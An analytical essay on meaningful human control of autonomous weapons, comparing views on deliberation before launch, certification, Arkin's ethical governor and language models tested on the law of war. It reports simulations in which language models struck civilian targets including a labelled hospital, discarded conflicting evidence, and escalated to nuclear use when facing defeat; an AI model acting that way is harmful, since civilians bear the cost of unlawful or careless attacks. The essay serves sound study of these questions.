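The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for one rule that fits every weapon. In *Filling the Empty Box*, they give human control three purposes: to catch a malfunction before it kills protected people, to make sure somebody is legally responsible, and to keep decisions about life and property with a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works.

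They adapt Sharkey's levels. By default, a person chooses the target, with or without a list from the software. States could then agree on exceptions:

- Approval control would be enough for targets that people had already chosen during planning, since the operator would only have to confirm that nothing relevant had changed.
- Approval control would also be the minimum for weapons aimed at people in places without civilians. The example is a South Korean sentry gun on the edge of the demilitarised zone, where somebody must still check for the wounded and the surrendering.
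- Veto control could be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and shells.

Long loitering, swarming and decision-making based on machine learning make a weapon less predictable, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would count each as a strong reason to return to the default.

This scheme is easier to reconcile with existing weapons than Sharkey's. It could allow Phalanx to run under veto control, which Sharkey's levels would forbid even when a missile is seconds away. It would restrict the Harpy more than Phalanx, because under the default rule a person would have to pick each radar. The ICRC might accept the Harpy over an empty stretch of desert, for a limited time and with some means of supervision, because an air defence radar is military by nature. The disagreement is over whether a stable type of target makes up for a long search.

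Sharkey's worry about automation bias also applies to the exception for planned targets. An operator who has been told to expect a command post is less likely to notice that the building has become a clinic. Amoroso and Tamburrini would train operators to question the machine, and would require weapons to present their data and the reasons for a proposed attack in a form people can understand. In 2019 they conceded that meeting these requirements was still technically difficult for weapons that rely on neural networks.

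### Heller's objection: real soldiers

Heller accepts most of the psychology but uses it to argue against the critics. When they compare machines with people, he argues, they imagine a soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly, controls his fear and anger, and then does what he has decided to do. He returns to the example of the children with the toy guns and makes it more realistic. In his version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire by reflex.

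Some of Heller's evidence is about exhausted infantry and poor marksmanship, which matters little to an operator in a control room, but other parts apply directly. In one set of experiments, Patriot operators judged aircraft that gave conflicting signs of being friendly or hostile, and their mistakes depended on whether the misleading sign came early or late. In another study, naval air defence officers worked through six realistic 18-minute scenarios. The officers favoured evidence for the conclusion they had already reached, and the experienced ones were as biased as the trainees.

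The hardest case for Sharkey is the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. The military expected a suicide attack with a particular type of car, and drone crews followed a car of that type for about eight hours before firing. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to Heller, the general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief. Time may be necessary for deliberation but doesn't guarantee it, since the crews had a live picture and far more time than any Phalanx operator and still discounted the signs that they were wrong.

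Sharkey and Heller agree that hurried people reason badly. Sharkey concludes that armies must give operators the conditions for slow reasoning, while Heller concludes that combat will never provide those conditions and that people should do their thinking before the weapon is launched.

Sharkey's answer to human failings has been to train soldiers better, monitor them and hold them responsible. But reviews for the American and Canadian militaries, which Heller cites, found that warning people about their biases does not reliably help, and that techniques such as arguing the opposite case take time that soldiers in combat often lack. Heller accepts that changing the circumstances in which people decide can work, but says that armies cannot choose the circumstances of combat. That is true of a patrol under fire, but he rejects the approach too early for remote operators, at least. The military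 has much more say over conditions in a drone control room, where it decides how long shifts last, how many screens each person watches and whether a colleague has the job of arguing against the strike.

Critics also reply that a soldier can be questioned afterwards, which is a real advantage. Investigators of the Kabul strike could ask the people involved what they had seen and believed, whereas a match score of 0.97 contains no such account. The answers still call for caution because, as Heller points out, people have limited insight into how they reach decisions.

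The appeal to punishment is a weaker reply, because soldiers who kill civilians through an honest mistake generally commit no war crime. Heller is right that this gap in criminal responsibility already exists without autonomous weapons. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. Still, people can be more careful when they expect to have to explain a decision, and Heller accepts that accountability improves judgement to some extent. An autonomous weapon has no such incentive, although the people who launch it do.

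Another reply, in *Programmed to Obey* (2025), concerns mercy. The paper opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do, because the law permits force against lawful targets but doesn't require it. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German enjoying the spring weather in plain view and frightened him away instead of shooting him. Heller sides with their sergeant, who complained that the man would now reveal the position of their trenches. He adds that such restraint is rare and hardly arises for a crew dropping bombs from 25,000 feet. The story shows that something would be lost if machines replaced those soldiers, but not that the loss would outweigh the lives saved if the machines made far fewer mistakes.

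The weakest part of Heller's case is his claim that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law better than soldiers. He has plenty of evidence that people fail, but this claim is a forecast based on improving sensors and software. He concedes that machines will struggle with some situations, including the children with toy guns. Their failures may also be more widespread than a recruit's panic on one patrol, because a flaw in recognition software affects every drone that runs it.

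Heller's evidence is weaker against the argument from discretion because that argument concerns what soldiers owe the people they attack, however often they fall short. A soldier who shoots a surrendering man by reflex has broken a duty, even if others do the same. But Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument requires that someone be able to carry out the duty. An operator with two seconds to judge each of a dozen alerts cannot consider any of them properly. Having that operator decide would satisfy the demand for a human decision without giving the people under attack the consideration it is supposed to secure.

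## The view that deliberation before launch is enough

If an operator cannot weigh anything in two seconds, people could deliberate before launch instead. On this view, engineers deliberate when they decide what a weapon should recognise, testers when they look for the conditions in which it fails, and commanders when they decide where it may go, for how long and against what. The weapon's own response can then be entirely automatic, and each of its limits reflects a judgement that people have already made. A drone that disarms itself after an hour, for example, ought to do so because somebody considered what could change on that road within an hour.

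### Thermostats, grenades and drones

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can control a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. He objects that demanding human control of each attack turns "meaningful human control" from a condition on using autonomous weapons into a disguised ban. Taken literally, this demand would also rule out some existing missile defences, and even simple munitions that split into several warheads, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions in which each one will strike.

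Wood compares such weapons to an office thermostat. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it adjusts the heating without further input from him. If a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to a meeting, he has a moral reason to warm the room, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. Wood then imagines a more advanced thermostat that learns to estimate how warm he feels. He puts on a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and the colleague suffers. Wood says that he forgot about his colleague but never lost control of the thermostat, even if he could set it only in the early morning.

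The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven hold that people have meaningful control over a system only if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. Wood replies that the law does not require this of any weapon. A grenade cannot tell a soldier from a child, so the person throwing it has to think first. The same is true of anti-tank mines and long-range artillery.

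An autonomous weapon gives its user more ways to act on such thinking. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Commanders could keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They could also add a camera, raise the match score it needs to attack, or load a list of markings it must never attack. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that people need to be in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

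This establishes responsibility better than it establishes deliberation. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. Elsewhere he says that control requires enough competence to foresee roughly what a weapon will do. These claims are hard to reconcile, and under the first, a commander could be in control without having weighed anything. The thermostat is also an easy case, because a colleague who is cold can complain or leave.

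Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets to people than about autonomous weapons. He argues that operators tend to defer to the software, and so give up their judgement while appearing to exercise it. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to consider bystanders and likely errors beforehand, because nobody will correct the weapon later. This nearly reverses Sharkey's ranking, in which a person choosing from the software's list is far better than a weapon that selects its own targets. But Wood's argument assumes that commanders do this thinking, and a busy commander can reuse the previous day's settings with as little thought as an operator who approves a recommended target.

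In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022) compares two ways of choosing targets. An operator might pick out a person who is wearing an enemy uniform, carrying a rocket launcher and approaching a base, or a commander might draw a box on a map and have a defence system attack anyone in it who fits that description. If the data are equally good, Davidovic sees no moral difference, only a practical question about which method works better. That condition matters because the operator can take account of anything visible, including the person putting the launcher down, whereas the system can use only what the description covers.

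She also points out that developers shape live decisions long before operators make them. In her example, testers keep rejecting correct identifications when something nearby looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading information from the display, and the testers start to agree with the software. Operators who later use that display in combat will approve attacks based on a picture that the developers adjusted to win their agreement.

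### Orders written while there is time to think

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes recording this earlier thinking in an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would write one for periods when a weapon is out of contact, acts too fast for anyone to follow, or does so little that a supervisor's attention would wander. Before signing, the commander would work with lawyers, engineers and other experts to simulate possible encounters, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones. Devitt argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, it should have a directive that sets out the justification, but she does not endorse any particular weapon.

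Suppose a navy wants an armed drone to patrol a square of sea, 20 kilometres on each side, from two until six in the morning and to attack one class of enemy missile boat. Devitt lists nine kinds of content for a directive. For this invented patrol, they might look like this:

1. Capabilities and weaknesses: the drone carries two missiles. From behind, it sometimes mistakes a coastguard cutter for the missile boat.
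2. Operating conditions: visibility is at least five kilometres, no ferry route crosses the square, and the local fishing fleet stays in port until seven.
3. Authorised mission: the drone may attack only this class of boat, only inside the square, only after viewing it from the side, and only if no other vessel is within two kilometres.
4. Legal obligations: the boats are warships and therefore lawful targets, but nobody may attack a crew that has surrendered.
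5. The commander's goals and attitude to risk: she would rather let a missile boat escape than hit a civilian ship, so the drone holds fire on doubtful matches.
6. Responsibility: the manufacturer answers for the recognition software, the commander for the choice of place and time, and a named officer for watching the radio link.
7. Safety: the drone disarms if it loses track of its own position, and at six o'clock in any case.
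8. Damage: if the drone comes down in the sea, a named ship recovers it.
9. Records: the drone stores images, match scores and times for every vessel it examines, including those it does not attack.

Writing all this down raises questions that a commander might overlook when giving a spoken order, such as whether the drone has kept to the time limit if it fires at 5:59 and the missile arrives at 6:01. A ship travelling at 20 knots crosses the square in about 32 minutes, so the traffic could change completely seven times during the patrol. A radar picture from two o'clock is therefore almost no guide to which ships will be there at five, and the commander has to rely on the usual pattern of traffic. If the fishing fleet sails early because the weather is good, one of her assumptions is false and the drone cannot detect the error.

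Devitt warns that medical directives have a poor record. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what eventually happens. She writes that there is a wealth of evidence that the documents are not linked to the outcomes that matter. She hopes for better results with weapons because users can restrict them to a few functions and a machine will not depart from what its commander authorised.

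But that obedience is also a weakness. A doctor or relative interprets a patient's directive and may realise that the patient was imagining a different illness, but nobody interprets the commander's directive when the drone finds a boat. The commander is also writing about the lives of people who have agreed to nothing, whereas patients write about their own treatment.

### Certifying the weapon instead of each shot

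Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she cites two military disasters to support this.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign in Yugoslavia, the US Air Force hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in a satellite-guided strike and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake.

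Five years earlier, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighters did not know. One investigation found 130 human errors.

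Cummings uses the cases to contrast fixed targets with moving ones. For a fixed target such as a warehouse, analysts and lawyers can spend days or weeks on the decision. The pilot who arrives over it is busy flying and watching for enemy missiles, so the most meaningful control comes when an official approves the target. A Tomahawk cruise missile can then hit it more accurately than a pilot can. With moving targets, people have to judge in a hurry and time pressure leads them to overlook evidence, and the Black Hawks were shot down even though people controlled the shot.

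She therefore wants certification at two levels. Officials would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Manufacturers and the armed forces would have to prove that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end American arms makers' protection from liability when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield.

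In 2019 she thought that no weapon relying on machine learning to find moving targets could meet her standard, and that engineers did not know how to test one properly. Recognition software has improved since then. But her standard is a comparison with people in combat conditions, so better scores on test pictures do not show that any weapon meets it.

The embassy bombing is awkward evidence for Cummings's position. Officials had the time, staff and review procedure that advance deliberation requires, and the bomb hit the location they had selected. Cummings accepts that people make mistakes at this level but replies that the line of accountability is clear. Clear accountability helps investigators, but it would not have prevented the bombing. The Black Hawk case supports her position better, though if a certified weapon had received its list of friendly aircraft from the same controller,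 the two helicopters would have been missing from that list too.

### What governments said in September 2026

Many governments deny that human judgement requires someone to supervise a weapon constantly. Several said so during the last week of the Geneva talks, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session. Denmark's delegate said that human involvement "does not necessarily require constant direct human control", and Bulgaria's used almost the same words. Israel's delegate said that people could exercise judgement through "system design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation". Singapore opposed a proposed requirement that people be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because an air defence crew may have only seconds. On the last day, according to another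 United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text allowed autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being".

Norway's delegate rejected constant control but did not accept that deliberation before launch is enough. The delegate objected to a draft sentence that seemed to mean "a pre-activation determination is enough", because the legal duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate worried that a commander could satisfy the same sentence by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even with no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from the capacity to act. Sri Lanka's delegate objected to the word "indirect" as a description of control, calling it "a critical legal loophole".

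The American delegation put more weight on care in its proposals. It considered three things always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. It wanted measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack only "to the extent feasible". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March the delegation had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

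Norway said the draft made clear that human control need not be constant and direct. Even Human Rights Watch (2026), which Wood criticises for demanding control over individual attacks, urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. By then, the dispute was mostly about whether people must be able to act on a new judgement after launch.

### When the facts change after launch

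Suppose that at four in the morning the drone finds a missile boat of the right class. It has viewed the boat from the side, and no other vessel is near. But the boat's engine room caught fire an hour ago, and the crew are on deck waving a white sheet. The software has identified the boat correctly, and the commander's reasoning at two o'clock was sound, but if the drone fires, it will kill people who are surrendering. The directive forbids this, but the drone cannot detect a surrender.

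The ICRC's example of a bus that soldiers use temporarily poses the same problem if they give it back while the weapon is in the air.

Wood answers that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that nobody fully controls outcomes. Singapore's delegate made a related legal point in Geneva, that the law considers expected effects and does not require perfect prediction. Both are right about changes that nobody could have expected. But a commander can expect that some crews will surrender and that buses will return to their routes, without knowing when.

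This matters more the faster the facts change. Suppose soldiers keep a bus for three hours on average and are equally likely to give it back at any moment. The chance that they have returned it within *t* hours of the last check is 1 − e^(−*t*/3). That is about one in a thousand for a missile that arrives ten seconds after the check, 28 per cent after an hour and 74 per cent after four hours. Wood holds that a longer delay calls for more precautions but does not in itself undermine control. But if a weapon will search for four hours without another check, the only precaution at launch that would help much is to leave buses off the list of targets.

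Defenders of advance deliberation can respond by proposing tighter limits. A shorter patrol gives the facts less time to change and the software fewer chances to make a mistake. If ten civilian ships an hour cross the square, and the software independently mistakes one in every 200 for a missile boat, a four-hour patrol has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false match. Halving the patrol cuts this to about 10 per cent. Choosing a night when only one ship an hour passes cuts the risk for the full four hours to 2 per cent. But even on a short patrol, a crew can surrender in the first minute. Splitting a four-hour patrol into four one-hour patrols also gains little unless somebody reconsiders the situation between them.

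A smaller area exposes fewer people and lets planners study it more closely. But the boundary restricts only the drone, so civilians who don't know about it can sail across. It also doesn't protect a crew that surrenders inside the area.

The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would exclude the bus. It would still allow attacks on a missile boat, which won't revert to civilian use. But the boat's crew can still surrender after the weapon is launched, and the boat may have picked up survivors from a sinking ferry. With survivors aboard, it is still a military object, but the expected civilian harm is no longer what the commander weighed.

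In the September session, Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted to restore the text's mention of limits on the number of engagements, which the chair had removed. Such a limit is especially useful for surrender, because an attack can itself lead people to surrender. For example, after a drone sinks one missile boat, the crew of a second boat who watched it sink may give up. If the drone has permission for only one engagement, a person has to look at the situation before it can fire again, though this does not help the crew of the first boat.

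Recall is the only human safeguard that lets people act on new facts once an attack is under way. It works only if somebody notices the white sheet, the radio link holds, and enough time remains. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. Before that point, the officer on watch may have spent hours looking at empty sea, and Devitt warns that people's attention fades when an autonomous system does very little.

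The commander also has to decide in advance what the drone should do if it loses the link. If it disarms, an enemy with a jammer can stop every attack. If it carries on, jamming makes recall impossible. Anyone who relies on recall has accepted that deliberation before launch is not enough, because a person must still watch the drone after launch and be ready to intervene.

Finland's delegate also suggested that a weapon's onboard software could abort an attack at any point in the operation. To spare the crew with the white sheet, the software would have to recognise a surrender at sea, at night, from what its camera could see. If it also had to recognise reasons to hold fire that the directive did not include, it would be doing more than carrying out the commander's earlier judgement.

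## The view that a machine could do the deliberating

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software in the late 2000s that was meant to recognise reasons to hold fire. He called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within safe limits. The governor checks each attack proposed by the weapon's ordinary control software before the weapon fires. It can block the attack or change how the weapon carries it out, but it cannot propose one.

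### How the governor works

Suppose the control software on a drone proposes to attack a convoy. The governor then works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is close to a hospital". One statement records whether the drone has identified the target with enough certainty, using a threshold that people set before the mission.
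2. It fetches the rules in force. Rules drawn from the laws of war stay in permanent memory, and nobody can change them without a special two-key permission. Rules for the particular mission are stored separately.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
4. It checks the obligations, which are orders to use force against certain kinds of target. If none applies, the governor blocks the attack, so a target can be lawful and still be left alone.
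5. It estimates the harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries one release point after another and keeps the one with the least expected damage to people and buildings. If even that damage is too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon.
6. It lets the attack through or blocks it. After a block, it tells the planning software which rule was responsible and warns the operator.

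A table limits damage to civilians and their property, using five levels of importance for the target and four levels of damage. The governor allows no such damage at the lowest level of importance and even heavy damage at the highest. Arkin's team described the values as purely hypothetical.

The governor rebuilds its statements and rechecks its rules each time the control software proposes an action. If a school bus pulled up beside the convoy and the sensors reported it, the next check could give a different result.

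Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated drone and described two cases in detail. In one, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral inside the permitted area. The control software proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies. The governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, finds a prohibition on attacking near one, and blocks the attack.

In the other case, an enemy convoy has a hospital to its west, a full apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The governor rejects every release point from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It finds one that spares both and allows the drop, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

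The software did some real weighing here, because nobody could have worked out before launch where the taxi would be. But people had already decided how much civilian harm an attack on a convoy of that importance could justify, and the governor only looked up their answer. The simulation also supplied the facts, so the governor never had to work out from a blurred image whether the people in the cemetery were soldiers. The team listed accurate identification as a major assumption. The two cases therefore show that the logic works as its designers intended once somebody has described the scene correctly, but getting that description right is the harder part of the problem.

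### A weapon with nothing to fear

Arkin argues for building such a machine by comparing it with soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he writes that he is convinced robots can behave better than people in battle, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

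Arkin's most distinctive argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching man is armed may shoot first because waiting could be fatal, but a commander can have a robot wait, move closer or even let the man fire first. Arkin adds that engineers can leave out fear and anger, and that a machine need not share people's confirmation bias, which he thinks contributed to the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

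The point about self-preservation is a good one, but it supports remote control as much as autonomy, since the pilot of an unarmoured drone is somewhere safe and can also risk losing the aircraft. It does not apply to weapons like Phalanx, because a ship's gun that holds fire puts the crew's lives at risk. A lack of fear also does not make a machine restrained unless somebody builds restraint in. If a commander with few drones left sets the software to protect them, it will shoot early even without emotion.

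Arkin called his results very preliminary. He considered several problems unsolved, including turning treaties into a form a machine can reason with and building perception good enough to tell combatants from civilians.

### From stored formulas to written reasoning

The governor's rule about landmarks is a formula that forbids an attack if the statements "target identified" and "target near a cultural landmark" are both true. It works only for things that somebody thought to turn into statements. If the sailors on a burning missile boat wave a white sheet and the software has no statement for surrender, the sheet has no effect on whether the attack is allowed.

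Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, loosen this restriction. They accept a scene described in ordinary words, and many can write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. A model given the description "crew on deck, waving a white sheet" may mention surrender even if its developers never listed white sheets.

Three US Army researchers, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe the same shift in military planning software. Older expert systems gave definite answers, but only within the picture of the world that an expert had given them, and they handled uncertainty badly. Language models are more flexible, but they can reason correctly from a false premise. The researchers' example is that if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, then penguins can fly. A model that starts from the premise that only soldiers use a certain road can conclude, by equally valid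 reasoning, that it should attack a school bus there. Separately, the model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

Some engineers now combine the two approaches. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a language model that makes decisions for a military checkpoint under ten written rules of engagement, and a second model that checks those decisions. One rule forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another requires the model to fall back on defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous, and a third prevents an operator from overriding the safety rules.

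This is a governor whose rules are written as sentences, so nobody has to define "ambiguous" in logic. But the rule helps only if the model detects the ambiguity. Lieblich raised the same problem about weapons that are supposed to freeze when a situation becomes too complex.

### Language models in simulated wars

No public test has had a language model decide whether to fire a real weapon. Researchers have instead given models exam questions about the rules or had them make decisions in simulated conflicts, and the two methods give quite different impressions.

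*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. The best model scored about 95 per cent. One question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians, and the right answer is that it may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would need to know. Some questions have little to do with combat, such as one about officers' financial disclosures.

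Johns and colleagues did not prompt the models to reason before answering, because they thought a suitable model should "instinctively retrieve" the correct rule. Their test therefore comes closer to measuring good automatic responses than deliberation.

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model and one of the two top scorers, did much worse when it had to act. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each run, a single model played six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing a hospital. The model had to write out its reasoning as well as its choices.

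Drinkall used four measures: the number of strikes on purely civilian targets, the number on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and the average and highest expected civilian deaths across both kinds of strike. The death figures came from past attacks on similar places, with 5 deaths expected for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
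|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike also rose as the conflicts went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

The menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, and the models sometimes chose it anyway after writing out their reasoning, so these were not errors of recognition. Such choices were rare. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices in a run, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about one choice in 70. Drinkall points out that half the menu consisted of strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that no people played the same game for comparison. GPT-4o's exam score and its conduct in the simulation come from different tasks,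 but together they suggest that knowledge of the law should not be treated as evidence that a model will apply it.

All three models are now old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones in January and February 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. It built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names and asked each model for a course of action. Experts in military law wrote the checklists used to judge the answers. When a legal limit applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 per cent. Much smaller models, of the kind that might fit on a drone, did far worse.

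Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. Models that mentioned more of the relevant legal limits broke fewer of them, and Li and colleagues conclude that the main fault was failing to notice a limit rather than noticing it and going ahead anyway. Roughly the opposite happened with Drinkall's labelled hospital. In a long scenario, the hospital may be one of dozens of details, which could make it easier to miss.

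Five of these models ran the scenarios both with and without written reasoning, which is the comparison most relevant to deliberation. Reasoning raised compliance for all five, by between 2.5 and 5.5 percentage points. For the four larger models, this removed between a quarter and a third of the violations. Reasoning hardly improved their tactics. Models that reasoned first were more likely to write down that they should check whether a target was protected, and then to take account of the answer.

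This is the best evidence so far that reasoning before an attack can make a language model's decision more lawful, though with a large reservation about the scoring. Three language models did the scoring using the experts' checklists, and two of them were also among the five models being compared. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts about 89 per cent of the time, so a 2.5-point difference for any single model could be noise. The consistent direction across all five models is more persuasive than any single model's figure.

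The models did worse when information was missing or conflicting. When Li and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the sentences describing a scenario, the tactical score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.74 out of 1, and at 60 per cent it fell to 0.52. Conflicting reports lowered the score more, to 0.48 when they replaced 40 per cent of the details. People would presumably do worse with half the facts missing too. More worryingly, the models did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification. If details about terrain and civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, they often just compared the troop numbers. When two reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other.

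This counts against Arkin's hope that machines would avoid the human habit of settling on an explanation too early. He was thinking of a different kind of software, and nothing in a language model resembles a frightened crew. But language models learned from human writing, and they seem able to discard inconvenient evidence even without fear.

Models can also write out a great deal of reasoning and still, in practice, never choose some of the options available to them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On every turn, each model had to assess the situation, predict its opponent's move and then choose an action. Together they wrote about 780,000 words, or about 1,200 per decision. They could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they sometimes reduced the level of violence,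 but none of them ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. One model that was passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline.

A nuclear crisis differs greatly from a case involving a drone and a truck, and a game with a winner may discourage giving way. Even so, 1,200 words can look like careful thought to someone who reads only one decision, and only the full set of games shows that the models never chose some of the options they were supposedly considering.

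Few of these studies include people, but for *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave language models and military officers the same ten disguised battles to analyse. They judge that the models could be valuable in support, but that it would be premature to put AI in command on its own. Their test was about planning, and a similar comparison on the law of targeting would be more useful here.

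### When waiting is worth something

If software can hold fire, it also has to decide how long to keep looking. Suppose that drones find 1,000 trucks that look military to their cameras, and that 950 of them are. Suppose also that each military truck destroyed counts as a gain of 1 and each civilian truck hit as a loss of 9. By the earlier rule for the truck case, firing has a better expected result than holding fire whenever a truck is more than 90 per cent likely to be military.

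At 95 per cent, the software fires at every truck. The total is 950 − (9 × 50) = 500.

Now suppose that each drone first flies round to look at its truck from the side. From there, nine out of ten military trucks look military and nine out of ten civilian trucks look civilian. Of the 950 military trucks, 95 look civilian, and so do 45 of the 50 civilian ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a truck is military even though it looks civilian from the side:

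(0.95 × 0.1) ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

That is below 90 per cent, so the software holds fire. It attacks only the 860 trucks that still look military. Of these, 855 are military and 5 are not, so the total rises to 855 − (9 × 5) = 810. The extra look is worth taking unless more than about 38 per cent of the trucks would drive away in the meantime.

Suppose instead that each drone stays where it is and uses the same camera again. Whatever made a civilian truck look military the first time, perhaps its colour or a tarpaulin, is still there. Only 2 of the 50 civilian trucks now look civilian, along with 19 of the military ones. The probability that one of these 21 trucks is military is 19 ÷ 21, or just over 90 per cent, so the software fires at them as well as at all the others. The total is still 500, so waiting achieved nothing. If any military trucks escaped during the wait, the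 result is worse than firing at once.

The value of waiting is the expected result of the best choice after the new look, minus the result of the best choice now, minus any loss caused by the delay. If every outcome of the look leads to the same action, the first two terms are equal and waiting brings only the loss. If an engineer assumed that the camera's second look was as informative as the side view, the software would also report 99 per cent certainty about trucks that are still only 95 per cent likely to be military.

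Thinking longer can help even without a new look at the target, if it brings out something the software had not yet used. For example, written reasoning can connect a white sheet with surrender, even though it cannot improve the picture of the truck. That is probably why reasoning improved legal compliance in the test by Li and colleagues even though the models received no extra facts. With or without a new look, the extra time must be able to produce something that would stop the attack. Software is not deliberating while it spends 30 seconds rerunning the same match or composing a justification for an attack it will carry out anyway.

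### Does weighing by a fixed procedure count?

Even if engineers solved these problems and built a weapon that held fire whenever a careful person would, it might still be following a procedure that somebody else had given it. People disagree about whether following such a procedure could ever be deliberation.

On the more demanding view, an agent deliberates only if it can question its own rules. Lieblich's argument about discretion relies on something like this. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues more broadly that machines that are both generally intelligent and good would have to make their own moral judgements. But Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible to worry that robots will lack capacities that human moral decisions depend on, such as empathy. The philosopher Andreas Matthias rejects the idea of morally acting war drones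 outright. He told Reisener and Lehr, in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, that the use of autonomous war robots could be justified only in an alternative universe.

This test would exclude Arkin's governor, which can report that the rule about landmarks blocked an attack but cannot question that rule. It would admit most soldiers, including those who usually obey without much thought, because they can question an order. Language models are harder to classify because they will write several paragraphs questioning any rule on request. Someone who cares only about the ability to question rules might admit a model if its questioning changed what it did, but someone who thinks empathy is essential would not.

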